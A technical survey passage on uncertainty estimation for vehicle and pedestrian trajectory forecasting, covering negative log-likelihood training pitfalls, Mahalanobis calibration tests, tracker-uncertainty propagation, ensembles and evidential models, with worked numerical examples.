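A forecaster can score well on a leaderboard even if the widths it predicts are wrong. The most common way to represent those widths is to predict a Gaussian distribution, or a mixture of several, for each future time step. The network learns these distributions by minimising the negative log-likelihood (NLL).

### Five numbers for each time step

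For each step $t$, the network outputs a mean position $\mu_t$, which has two coordinates, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_t$, which has three distinct entries. The positions of equal density form ellipses. The mean sets their centre, and the covariance sets their size, elongation and tilt. The NLL of the true position $y_t$ is

$$\text{NLL}_t = \log 2\pi + \tfrac12 \log\det\Sigma_t + \tfrac12\,(y_t-\mu_t)^\top \Sigma_t^{-1}(y_t-\mu_t) .$$

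The term $\log 2\pi$ is a constant. The determinant term grows with the area of the ellipse, so it penalises vague forecasts. The last term is half the squared Mahalanobis distance $D^2$, where $D$ is the error measured in units of the predicted spread, so it penalises errors that are large relative to that spread.

Suppose a forecaster's squared errors average 4 m² and it uses the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in both directions. The average NLL is lowest, at 3.5, when $\sigma$ is 1.4 m. Making $\sigma$ nearly three times larger (4 m) raises the NLL to 4.7, and making it smaller by the same factor (0.5 m) raises it to 8.5.

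For a mixture, the NLL takes the logarithm of the weighted sum of the components' densities, as in the step-wise loss that Knoche and colleagues used, so it no longer splits into a size term and an error term. Hetzel, Turacan and colleagues (2026) point out in *DD-MDN* that components far from the outcome contribute little to the sum, so each training example mainly adjusts the components near it.

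### Hard cases written off as noise

Training adjusts the mean in proportion to the gradient of the loss. For one coordinate, that gradient is

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{NLL}}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu - y}{\sigma^2} .$$

Dividing by the predicted variance is a problem because it gives easy cases more influence on training than difficult ones. Suppose a car following its lane has an error of 0.2 m and a predicted $\sigma$ of 0.2 m, while a turning car has an error of 4 m and a predicted $\sigma$ of 4 m. The gradients with respect to the predicted mean are 5 and 0.25, so the easy case's gradient is 20 times as large. Under squared error, the turning car's gradient would be 20 times as large instead.

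*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli et al., 2022) showed that this imbalance reinforces itself. Where the network fits badly, it learns a large variance, which shrinks the gradient, so the fit there barely improves. On a sine curve with almost no noise, a network trained with NLL still missed part of the curve after 10 million updates, whereas training on squared error found the best fit within 100,000. The true mean minimises the expected NLL, so the fault lies in the training process, not the score.

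Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies the loss of each case by $\sigma^{2\beta}$ and treats that factor as a constant when computing the gradient. The gradient on the mean becomes $(\mu-y)/\sigma^{2-2\beta}$. Setting $\beta=0$ gives the ordinary NLL, and $\beta=1$ gives the mean the same gradient as squared error. With $\beta=0.5$, the gradients on the mean from the two cars in the example are equal in magnitude.

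In a task where a network predicts how a robot arm will move an object, β-NLL with $\beta=0.5$ cut the typical error by 41% and also improved the likelihood. In a simpler task with a sliding object, it cut the error by two thirds. Plain NLL had neglected the cases that mattered most in that task, the ones involving physical interactions. When estimating depth from photographs, however, $\beta=0.5$ gave a worse likelihood than plain NLL. Seitzer and colleagues conclude that the modeller has to decide whether the hard cases are noise or worth learning. They didn't test on traffic data, but a forecaster trained mostly on cars going straight could plausibly neglect turns in the same way.

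### Parked cars and unlimited density

With a parked car, the network can make the opposite mistake, because NLL has no lower bound and keeps falling as the ellipse shrinks. Knittel, Hawasly and colleagues (2022), in *DiPA*, calculate that it stops falling only at about −710 for a single case, a limit set by the smallest number a computer can store. The shrinking variance also makes training unstable, a problem that *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* traces to work from 2018. With a $\sigma$ of 1 cm, an error of 2 cm produces a gradient of 200, compared with 5 for the moving car above.

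Knittel and colleagues propose capping the predicted density at the peak value of a Gaussian with a $\sigma$ of 10 cm, because a planner gains nothing from tighter bounds. With this cap, the NLL of a step cannot fall below −2.77. On INTERACTION, a dataset of junctions, roundabouts and merges, the cap raised their forecaster's NLL at 1 second from −4.82 to −2.09. On NGSIM, a highway dataset, it raised the NLL at 5 seconds only from 2.60 to 2.61, since few forecasts are that narrow at 5 seconds. They also found that some earlier papers had computed NLL in feet and others in metres. The difference in units shifts the NLL by 2.4 per step, far more than the gap between the leading methods.

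In *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting*, Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021) argue more broadly that maximising likelihood pushes every forecast towards a spike on the true position. This is true for a single recorded outcome. Averaged over outcomes the network cannot foresee, a forecast that is too narrow has a lower log-likelihood than one of the right width, as the example with a $\sigma$ of 0.5 m shows. However, a network can partly memorise its training paths. Its errors on those paths are then smaller than on new data, so the widths it learns are too small for new data.

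### Missing links between time steps

Most Gaussian forecasters sum the NLL of separate steps, so they don't learn from the loss how the error at one step relates to the error at the next. Suppose a forecaster gives a pedestrian's position a $\sigma$ of 0.5 m at two moments 0.4 seconds apart. If the errors are independent, the distance covered between the two moments has a standard deviation of 0.71 m, or 1.8 m/s, which is more than walking speed. If the errors have a correlation of 0.98, the standard deviation is 0.25 m/s. Both forecasts have the same step-by-step NLL, but paths sampled from the independent one jump around from step to step.

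A joint covariance matrix would include these links, but for 12 steps in the plane it has 300 distinct entries, compared with 36 for 12 separate matrices. Hetzel and colleagues leave out the links to keep the matrix manageable, and rely on several modes to represent different courses over time. Each mode connects the mean positions into a whole path, but the errors around that path remain independent from one time step to the next.

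### Mixtures whose components merge

Mixtures can also train badly because the loss shares each update among the components according to their predicted weights, which are poor early in training. Knittel and colleagues found that the components then drift together. *AeroCast* (2026), which forecasts the paths of flying obstacles, describes a similar failure in which all the components spread over the data and none comes close to the true path. It addresses this by adding a small squared-error term on the component with the highest weight.

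Knittel and colleagues instead change how each training example is weighted across the components. Half of the weight goes to the component closest to the true path, and the other half is shared according to how well each component fits the outcome. On NGSIM with five modes, this reduced minFDE from 1.75 m to 0.86 m and the miss rate from 32% to 7%. The NLL at 5 seconds was 2.61, compared with 2.60 for standard training, so NLL at that horizon barely distinguished a forecaster with separate modes from one whose modes had merged.

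### The Mahalanobis test

If a Gaussian forecast is right, $D^2$ follows a known distribution, the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The probability that the outcome falls within a given squared distance $r$ is

$$P(D^2 \le r) = 1 - e^{-r/2} .$$

The one-sigma ellipse, where $r=1$, should therefore contain 39% of outcomes. This is lower than the 68% for a single variable because an outcome in the plane has to be close to the mean in both directions at once. A square reaching one sigma each way contains $0.68^2$, or 46%, and the ellipse also cuts off the corners. The ellipse with coverage $c$ has squared distance $r = -2\log(1-c)$, which is 4.61 for 90% coverage.

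Because $D^2$ has no units, an evaluator can pool forecasts for pedestrians and cars across time steps, count how many outcomes fall inside each ellipse and compare the counts with the formula. If a forecaster predicts a $\sigma$ of 0.5 m in each direction but its errors have a $\sigma$ of 1 m, the average $D^2$ will be four times as large as it should be.

| Ellipse | Squared distance | Share inside if correct | Share inside for this forecaster |
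|---|---|---|---|
| One sigma | 1 | 39% | 12% |
| Two sigma | 4 | 86% | 39% |
| 90% | 4.61 | 90% | 44% |
| Three sigma | 9 | 99% | 68% |

The stated 90% ellipse has a radius of 1.1 m, but the correct radius is 2.1 m. A car that keeps just outside the stated ellipse when passing a cyclist would be a metre too close. Someone who expects a one-sigma ellipse to contain 68% of outcomes could also make the opposite mistake and accept as calibrated a model whose ellipses are about 50% too wide.

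Multiplying every covariance matrix by four fixes this forecaster, but other faults are harder to fix. Suppose four fifths of errors have a $\sigma$ of 0.5 m and the rest have a $\sigma$ of 2 m, and the forecaster cannot distinguish the two cases. The single Gaussian with the lowest NLL has a $\sigma$ of 1 m. Its one-sigma ellipse contains 72% of outcomes, which is too many, and its three-sigma ellipse contains 94%, which is too few, so no rescaling can correct both.

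Like other pooled checks, the test can miss failures at turns, and it cannot detect missing dependence between time steps. For a mixture, one can draw samples from the forecast and compute the share that have a higher density than the true position. If the forecast is calibrated, that share is below 90% in 90% of cases.

### Training directly for calibration

In March 2026, Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues turned the Mahalanobis test into a training loss. For all the pedestrians at one time step, they compute $D^2$, smooth the values into a continuous curve so that gradients exist, and measure the average gap between that curve's cumulative distribution $\hat F$ and the chi-squared one, $F_{\chi^2}$. They add the average error of the predicted mean:

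$$L = \beta\, \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \bigl|\hat F(c_j) - F_{\chi^2}(c_j)\bigr| + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\mu_i - y_i| .$$

The points $c_j$ are evenly spaced values of $D^2$, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two parts. The loss replaces NLL and leaves the network unchanged.

They tested it on ETH and UCY, two small collections of pedestrian recordings, using 3.2 seconds of history to forecast the next 4.8 seconds. The table shows the coverage of one network, Social-LSTM, averaged over four groups of scenes. One of the losses is NLL plus a direct penalty on the Mahalanobis distance.

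| Training loss | One sigma | Two sigma | Three sigma | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct Gaussian | 39% | 86% | 99% | |
| NLL | 54% | 78% | 89% | 0.95 m |
| NLL plus distance penalty | 74% | 92% | 96% | 1.27 m |
| Calibration loss | 48% | 83% | 94% | 0.77 m |

With the NLL model, too many outcomes fall near the centre of the forecast and too many fall far from it, like the mixed errors in the example above. The calibration loss reduces both faults but doesn't eliminate them, perhaps because the output is still one Gaussian per step. Across four networks and four groups of scenes, it reduced average coverage error in 15 of 16 comparisons. The average distance error rose in nine, usually by a few centimetres, but for one network on the ETH scenes it rose from 1.14 to 3.25 m. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues attribute that increase to overfitting on a very small dataset.

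They also let a simulated robot plan its way through the recorded crowds. With the calibration loss, it reached its goal more often in 10 of the 16 comparisons and less often in five. For the network whose error had nearly tripled, the robot's success rate rose from 80% to 91%, a difference of five scenarios out of 44, but the average trip took twice as long. Wider ellipses made the robot more cautious, and a planner that just kept a larger distance might have gained as much.

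The covariance enters the loss only through the pooled distribution of $D^2$, so a network could achieve a low loss with widths unrelated to how hard each case is, as the earlier example of random Cauchy widths shows. NLL, by contrast, rewards widths that follow the difficulty. The evaluation measured coverage and distance but not the size of the ellipses, so it doesn't show whether the widths remained informative.

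### Calibration from a mixture and more data

DD-MDN, published in February 2026, keeps the NLL. Its network uses diffusion, a procedure borrowed from image generators, to refine random noise in a few steps into the means, covariances and weights of a mixture. The same means and covariances serve both a step-wise and a path-wise mixture, the two kinds that Knoche and colleagues compared. Training minimises the step-wise NLL plus 0.05 times the path-wise NLL. The small factor lets the path-wise term join the means into plausible paths without disturbing calibration at each step. The method also removes low-weight components during training. Hetzel and colleagues call the result self-calibrating because it needs no correction afterwards.

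Hetzel and colleagues score calibration as a reliability percentage, where 100% is perfect. On three pedestrian benchmarks, DD-MDN averaged 91.8%, 94.3% and 98.3%, against 85.9%, 87.6% and 89.2% for the best competitor on each. The comparison somewhat favours DD-MDN, because the competitors output only paths and Hetzel and colleagues had to estimate a density from 10,000 samples of each forecast. Part of the gap may come from that estimate.

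Diffusion accounts for little of the model's reliability. On three larger datasets, each with at least 40,000 samples, the full model's average reliability was 93.6% to 99.2%, compared with 92.4% to 97.9% for a version that computed the mixture with plain linear layers. Diffusion helped more at the worst confidence level, where it raised reliability on one dataset from 91.7% to 98.0%.

The two studies appear to disagree about whether NLL harms or helps calibration. They used different measures and data splits, but a likely reason for the disagreement is that a mixture, unlike a single Gaussian, can combine a narrow centre with wide tails. The larger datasets probably also helped by making memorisation harder. DD-MDN still produced forecasts that were too broad in crowded scenes.

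### From pedestrians to vehicles

Both studies tested pedestrians only. The chi-squared formula holds for any Gaussian, but several of the results may not transfer to cars. A pedestrian covers perhaps 7 m in 4.8 seconds and can turn in any direction, so an ellipse is a reasonable shape for the error. A car may cover 60 m along a curved lane, and its likely positions then form a curved band that one ellipse fits badly. DD-MDN's map of the surroundings extends 10 m from the pedestrian, which a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a second. Vehicle data also contain many parked cars, whose tiny errors would distort a pooled calibration loss. The robot in the planning test was limited to 3 m/s and could avoid most collisions by waiting.

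### Uncertainty in acceleration and turning

*Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, from October 2026, uses a network that predicts one Gaussian for a car's acceleration and another for its yaw rate, the speed at which its heading changes. At every step, the method draws 16 values of each and runs them through a kinematic bicycle model, a simple set of equations for how a vehicle moves. The spread of the resulting paths gives a covariance matrix for each future position. Using several versions of the network adds further spread, which represents epistemic uncertainty.

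The data come from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and the task is to forecast 5 seconds of motion from 3 seconds of history. The original network, without uncertainty outputs, had a final error of 1.76 m on 2,747 test scenes. A related model that predicted positions directly, without the vehicle equations, had a final error of 2.65 m. Averaging five networks with the new uncertainty outputs reduced the error to 1.49 m.

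The equations keep each sampled path physically consistent, but the draws are independent at every step. Suppose a driver's acceleration is uncertain by 0.5 m/s². If the driver holds that unexpected acceleration for 5 seconds, the position is off by 6 m. If the deviation is redrawn ten times a second, most of it cancels, and the typical error is about 1 m. Part of the network's loss scores the resulting positions, so the network can compensate by predicting larger variances. The sampled drivers then alternate between braking and accelerating, and a steady change of speed remains rare.

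The calibration of the raw forecasts is unclear because the reported results conflict. In one table, the 95% ellipses contain only 62% of outcomes for the five-network version and 67% for the version with one randomly thinned network, which would be severe overconfidence. According to the description of the calibration plot, however, coverage is above the stated level at most confidence levels and close to it near 95%. A conformal correction, covered in a later section, brought coverage to between 95% and 96% for both versions.

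### Passing on the tracker's uncertainty

All these forecasters treat the observed past as exact. In a car, it comes from a tracker, software that links detections of the same object over time. Many trackers compute a covariance matrix for each position, but most forecasters discard it. In the Tempe crash, the lost uncertainty was about the pedestrian's class, but noisy positions can also mislead a forecast.

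Ivanovic and colleagues gave the tracker's covariance to the forecaster Trajectron++ as an extra input. They argued that this would not be enough, because training on the likelihood does too little to widen the forecasts. They therefore added a loss that measures the statistical distance between the forecast and a Gaussian centred on the true future position, with the tracker's covariance. The table shows the coverage of forecasts 3 seconds ahead for vehicles in nuScenes, using inputs from a real detector and tracker.

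| Training | One sigma | Two sigma | Three sigma | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct Gaussian | 39% | 86% | 99% | |
| Likelihood only (Trajectron++) | 4% | 15% | 21% | 3.66 m |
| Distance loss only | 66% | 87% | 95% | 3.13 m |
| Both | 36% | 55% | 67% | 3.09 m |

The three-sigma region of Trajectron++ had contained 53% of outcomes when the model was given annotated positions instead of real detections, so the errors of a real perception system made its overconfidence much worse. The combined loss helped a great deal, but a third of outcomes still fell outside a region that should miss 1%. The distance loss alone gave better coverage in the outer regions, but its NLL was much worse (3.07 against 0.57) and its forecasts strayed into other lanes. Its target, the tracker's covariance, is also a questionable measure of future uncertainty, because it describes how precisely the car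 can be located and doesn't reflect whether the driver will turn.

A tracker can also be unsure which detection belongs to which person. Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, a study from August, include this doubt through the law of total variance. Suppose candidate detection $k$ has weight $w_k$, position $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$, and $\bar\mu$ is the weighted average position. Then

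$$\Sigma_{\text{total}} = \sum_k w_k \Sigma_k + \sum_k w_k (\mu_k-\bar\mu)(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^\top .$$

The first sum is the average uncertainty about where each candidate is. The second is the spread between the candidates, which is zero when there is only one. For example, if two people are 2 m apart and equally likely to be the tracked person, and each one's position has a standard deviation of 0.3 m, then along the line between them the location variance is 0.09 m² and the spread adds 1 m², for a total standard deviation of 1.04 m. If one of them has a weight of 95%, the spread adds only 0.19 m², and the total standard deviation falls to 0.53 m. The formula keeps only a mean and a covariance, so when the two people are equally likely, the forecaster receives a mean position midway between them, although the tracked person is probably close to one of the two candidate positions.

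Da Silva Martins and colleagues derive the location term roughly, from the size of the detection box and the detector's confidence, and note that it is not a calibrated estimate. They also train on paths with artificial errors that persist over time, as real tracking errors do, and use a second network, trained on clean paths, as a teacher.

On real tracker output from the VIRAT surveillance videos, the full method raised the 95% coverage of the pedestrian forecaster MART from 75.5% to 98.5%. The area of its ellipses fell from 11.2 to 4.9 m², and minADE with 20 paths fell from 1.09 to 0.43 m. For another forecaster, VISTA, on video from Oxford, the method raised coverage from 25.6% to 86.2% but made the ellipses almost ten times larger.

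Training on noisy paths accounts for much of this gain. For VISTA in Oxford, it cut minADE from 1.57 to 0.64 m, and adding the teacher cut it further to 0.56 m. A version trained on the same noise, but with plain coordinates as input and output, reached 0.72 m, so including the uncertainty cut the error by about 11%. These tests, too, involve only pedestrians filmed by surveillance cameras. The method does not handle missed detections or cases where the tracker has already switched to the wrong person.

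## Ensembles and evidential models: separating ambiguity from ignorance

A forecast can be wide because the junction is ambiguous or because the scene is unfamiliar to the model, and the planner cannot tell which from the width alone. It should leave room for each likely path at an ambiguous junction, but distrust the forecast itself in an unfamiliar scene. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Stochasticity in Motion* for measuring the two kinds of uncertainty separately. A car could then, for example, ask a human to take over when epistemic uncertainty, the kind caused by unfamiliar scenes, is high.

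*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, illustrates the difference with weather forecasts. A forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can estimate it at 20% from so little data that the estimate is doubtful. The survey notes that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to someone who is forced to decide. A car that must immediately decide whether to brake is in that position. The distinction is more useful when there is more time to decide, such as when choosing whether to slow down early or which recordings to add to the training set.

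### Variance and entropy

The usual calculations start from $M$ models whose forecasts are averaged with equal weight. For one coordinate, let model $m$ predict the mean $\mu_m$ and the variance $\sigma_m^2$. The law of total variance, which Da Silva Martins and colleagues applied to uncertain detections, gives the total as

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \frac1M\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac1M\sum_m (\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2 ,$$

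where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025), which plans around pedestrians, treats the mean of the variances as aleatoric and the variance of the means as epistemic.

Suppose two models forecast how far a car will travel in the next second. One predicts 8 m and the other 12 m, each with a variance of 1 m². The average variance is 1 m², and the spread of the two means around 10 m adds 4 m². The total is therefore 5 m², of which 4 m² is epistemic. Now suppose both models predict the same equal mixture of 8 m and 12 m, with a variance of 1 m² around each peak. The total is again 5 m², but none of it is epistemic because the models agree. The combined forecast is the same in both cases, so checking its calibration cannot show whether the split between epistemic and aleatoric variance is right.

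Variance can also miss disagreement. If one model predicts the mixture and the other a single peak at 10 m, their means coincide and the formula gives an epistemic variance of zero. Entropy compares whole distributions instead. The entropy $H(p)$ of a forecast $p$ is its expected NLL when outcomes really follow $p$, and it splits as

$$H\Bigl(\frac1M\sum_m p_m\Bigr) = \frac1M\sum_m H(p_m) + I .$$

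The average entropy of the models is the aleatoric part. The remainder, $I$, is the epistemic part. It is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of model, or how much observing the outcome would tell us about which model generated it. For the two models that disagree, the total of 2.05 is 1.42 aleatoric and 0.63 epistemic. For the two identical mixtures, all 2.05 is aleatoric.

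Mutual information cannot exceed $\log M$, which is 0.69 for two models and 1.10 for three. If the predictions were 40 m apart instead of 4 m, the epistemic variance would rise from 4 to 400, but the mutual information would rise only from 0.63 to 0.69. Mutual information shows that the models disagree but depends little on how far apart their predictions are, which a planner also needs to know.

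A single Gaussian has a simple formula for its entropy. A mixture does not, because its log-density is the logarithm of a sum, and the integral over all outcomes has no closed form. One therefore draws $N$ samples $y_n$ from the forecast and uses the average

$$\hat H = -\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N \log p(y_n) .$$

### Three forecasters at a time

Distelzweig and colleagues applied the entropy split to vehicles in nuScenes. Their estimator works as follows:

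1. Each of three models predicts several paths for a vehicle.
2. A Gaussian mixture is fitted to the final positions of each model's paths, unless the model already outputs one.
3. Equal numbers of samples come from the three mixtures. Scoring each sample under its own mixture gives the aleatoric part.
4. Scoring the pooled samples under the average of the three mixtures gives the total, and the difference is the epistemic part.

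Working with final positions keeps the estimate two-dimensional, but it ignores disagreement about how the vehicle gets there.

In Bayesian theory, the average should cover every possible setting of the network's weights, each weighted by its probability given the data. That distribution, the posterior, is impractical to compute for large networks, so researchers approximate it with an ensemble. Distelzweig and colleagues compared three kinds, built from the forecasters LaPred, LAformer and PGP. A deep ensemble has three separately trained copies of one forecaster. A dropout ensemble runs one trained network three times, switching off a different random selection of its units each time. A mixed ensemble has one of each forecaster. The table shows how strongly each uncertainty correlated with minADE over five paths for some of these combinations.

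| Forecasters | minADE | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed ensemble | 1.22 m | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| LAformer, deep ensemble | 1.20 m | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| LAformer, dropout | 1.28 m | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| LAformer, single | 1.51 m | 0.26 | 0.26 | |
| LaPred, deep ensemble | 1.34 m | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| LaPred, single | 1.53 m | 0.15 | 0.15 | |

Even the best correlation, 0.39, accounts for only about 15% of the variation in error. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of uncertainty complement each other, but for LAformer the epistemic part adds very little. The deep ensemble's aleatoric part alone has a correlation of 0.38, so most of the improvement over the single model came from averaging three estimates of ambiguity. LaPred is the exception, since disagreement between its copies predicted errors better than their average entropy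 did. The ensembles and single models chose their five paths differently, which may explain some of the gap in error.

To create unfamiliar scenes, the researchers reversed or shuffled the vehicle's past positions, set half of every vehicle's history to zero, or deleted three quarters of the lanes. Errors rose, and the correlation between total uncertainty and error mostly fell, so the uncertainty was less informative when it was needed more. In 41 of 42 combinations of ensemble and input change, mutual information still correlated better with error than the score from Robust Imitative Planning, which is the variance of the log-density across models.

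The epistemic part was also the clearest sign of damage. For the mixed ensemble, its median in the damaged scenes was above the upper quartile for ordinary scenes, except when half the history was blanked out. An alarm set at that quartile would therefore catch at least half of the scenes with the other kinds of damage, but would also go off in a quarter of ordinary scenes. Reversing the history is a much cruder change than moving to a new city, which the ensembles in the Shifts benchmark barely detected. The aleatoric part rose too, which isn't necessarily an error, because a forecaster without lanes has less information about where a car will go.

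The later highway forecaster in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* uses the variance split instead. It predicts a single future for each car, so it largely avoids the problem of multiple modes.

### Evidence from a single network

Running three networks takes about three times as much computation as running one. Evidential models are meant to estimate both kinds of uncertainty in a single run, by outputting a distribution over possible forecasts. *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (Marvi, Rist and colleagues, 2025) builds such a model on an existing forecaster, HiVT.

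For each coordinate of each predicted position, the network outputs four numbers, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The true position follows a Gaussian whose mean and variance are themselves unknown. The variance $\sigma^2$ follows an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the mean follows a Gaussian centred on $\gamma$ with variance $\sigma^2/\nu$. The whole is a normal-inverse-gamma distribution, and its two uncertainties are

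$$U_{\text{aleatoric}} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad U_{\text{epistemic}} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)} .$$

The parameter $\nu$ acts like a count of earlier observations of the mean. With $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ and $\nu=0.25$, the network gives an aleatoric variance of 1 and an epistemic variance of 4, the same split as the two models that disagreed.

A Dirichlet distribution does the same for the weights of the $K$ modes. The network outputs a positive number for each mode. A mode's weight is its number divided by the sum $S$ of all $K$ numbers, and the uncertainty about the weights is $K/S$. With six modes, outputs of 1 for every mode and outputs of 10 for every mode both give weights of one sixth, but the uncertainty is 1 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

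On Argoverse 2, the evidential model took 5.6 milliseconds per prediction, almost nine times faster than the sampling methods. The last column below divides R-AUC, the area under the error-retention curve, by the area that a random order would give.

| Method | minADE | R-AUC | Share of random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiVT, aleatoric widths only | 1.06 m | 0.37 | 70% |
| Dropout | 1.06 m | 0.40 | 75% |
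| Deep ensemble | 0.91 m | 0.34 | 75% |
| Evidential | 0.83 m | 0.32 | 77% |

The evidential model has the best R-AUC because its forecasts are more accurate. By this rough measure, it ranks its errors no better than the other models rank theirs, and plain HiVT, which has no epistemic term, does so best. The accuracy gain also depends on the dataset, and on Argoverse 1 minADE fell only from 0.62 to 0.60 m. On that dataset, the Dirichlet weights cut the calibration error of the mode probabilities from 0.04 to almost zero, but the confidence-weighted distance error rose from 1.85 to 1.94 m.

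Marvi and colleagues add the aleatoric and epistemic parts together and multiply the sum by the uncertainty about the modes, so their evaluation does not test the split. Their closest test is an experiment on choosing training data. They trained on half of Argoverse 2, then added the more uncertain half of the remaining scenes. The final model had a minADE of 0.81 m, compared with 0.85 m when the added scenes were random and 0.83 m with all the data. The result is useful, but a score for ambiguity could have produced it too by selecting complicated scenes. The most uncertain cases they show involve jerky driving and drivers whose next move depends on someone else.

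### SHIFT: distance from the training data

Manas, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification*, tie epistemic uncertainty to how far a scene lies from the training scenes. Their model, SHIFT (unrelated to the Shifts dataset), chooses among 415 fixed paths, which turns forecasting into classification. A network condenses the scene into a list of features, and a Gaussian process replaces the usual output layer. For each path, the uncertainty about the layer's weights has the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, where

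$$\Sigma^{-1} = I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top .$$

Here $\phi_i$ holds the transformed features of training scene $i$, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gives the path in that scene. Each training scene adds precision in the direction of its own features, so a new scene whose features point in another direction keeps most of its initial uncertainty. This works only if unfamiliar scenes get features unlike those of the training scenes, so spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can distort distances between scenes. Another layer represents aleatoric uncertainty by adding noise whose size depends on the scene.

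SHIFT also learns traffic rules before training on real paths. A language model wrote short programs that mark which of the 415 paths stay on the road, stop at red lights or give way, and experts checked the programs. On nuScenes, the top-ranked path was 4.15 m off on average, compared with 4.53 m for a simpler Gaussian-process model without the rules or the aleatoric layer. Without the rules, SHIFT's error was 4.22 m, so the aleatoric layer accounts for most of the gain. A forecast took 7.4 milliseconds, compared with 5.6 for the original network.

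Because nuScenes covers two cities, Manas and colleagues could train in one and test in the other.

| Trained in | Tested in | Simpler model | SHIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Singapore | 4.43 m | 4.28 m |
| Boston | Singapore | 4.82 m | 4.48 m |
| Boston | Boston | 4.50 m | 4.27 m |
| Singapore | Boston | 5.36 m | 4.97 m |

SHIFT loses somewhat less accuracy in the unfamiliar city, but these results measure only the forecasts and do not show whether the epistemic estimate rose when the city changed. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that all methods that treat only the last layer as uncertain fail to account for uncertainty about the features. If a network trained in Boston never learned to detect some characteristic of Singapore's roads, the last layer cannot react to it.

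### One outcome, two unknowns

Evidential models face a more basic objection. If a car ends up 3 m from its predicted position, that single error could be bad luck or a bad forecast. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, show that the training loss cannot separate the two. Under a normal-inverse-gamma forecast, the position itself follows a Student-t distribution, a bell shape with heavy tails. It has $2\alpha$ degrees of freedom, centre $\gamma$ and squared width

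$$w^2 = \frac{\beta(1+\nu)}{\nu\alpha} .$$

The network outputs four numbers, but only three quantities affect the likelihood. With $\alpha=2$, the settings $\beta=1$, $\nu=0.25$ and $\beta=4$, $\nu=4$ both give $w^2=2.5$, so every possible outcome has the same likelihood under both. But the first setting gives an aleatoric variance of 1 and an epistemic variance of 4, and the second gives the reverse.

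An extra penalty in the loss has to separate parameter settings that fit the data equally well. The penalty is the size of the error times $2\nu+\alpha$, so it pushes $\nu$ down wherever errors are large. Meinert and colleagues found that the errors in the first rounds of training mostly determine the final value of $\nu$, so the epistemic estimate reflects how quickly the network learned each region. They trained 50 networks on a cubic curve with noise of standard deviation 3. Epistemic uncertainty rose outside the range of the training data, as it should, but the estimated noise peaked at only about 0.7.

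Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose comparing such estimates with how much an ordinary model's predictions vary when it is trained on many fresh datasets of the same size. In a simulation with 100 such datasets, the evidential models' spread differed substantially from this reference, and its width depended largely on the strength of the penalty. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found a related fault in Dirichlet models for image classification. As the training set grew, accuracy improved but the epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. They prove that the common losses pull the network towards a target that does not depend on the amount of data.

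Meinert and colleagues nevertheless consider evidential regression a workable heuristic, provided that users rely only on relative values. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which models how people click on search results, takes the same view and uses early stopping and a term that rewards spread to keep the estimates from collapsing. Relative values are enough to pick out unusual scenes, but a planner needs absolute values if it adds the epistemic variance to the aleatoric variance to decide how much room to leave.

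To address this problem, Shen and colleagues train several models on different random subsets of the data, then train one network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. On images, this network's epistemic uncertainty shrank with more data, and it was among the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The car would still run only one network, but the developer would have to train several.

### What more data would remove

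Ensembles avoid the single-outcome objection, but they also rely on the assumption that epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition conflicts with the mutual-information measure. Suppose the training data contains no junctions of a certain kind, where either 90% of drivers give way or 90% go first, and nothing in the data hints at which. The best forecast is 50%. Its entropy is 0.69 nats, of which 0.37 is epistemic because knowing the local habit would remove it. More recordings from the streets already in the data would not reduce that part, but a few visits to such a junction would.

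An ensemble can miss this uncertainty altogether. Young trained eight small networks on an abstract version of the problem. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because every network learned to answer 50%. The true uncertainty was 0.368 throughout. The combined forecast was also well calibrated, so no calibration check would have revealed this failure.

That result holds only if training leads every network to the same best answer. An ensemble trained once on one dataset is closer to another case Young analyses, where many different networks fit the data perfectly. For linear models in that case, the ensemble's variance is proportional to the square of the scale of the random starting weights, so doubling the scale quadruples the "epistemic" variance even though the data haven't changed.

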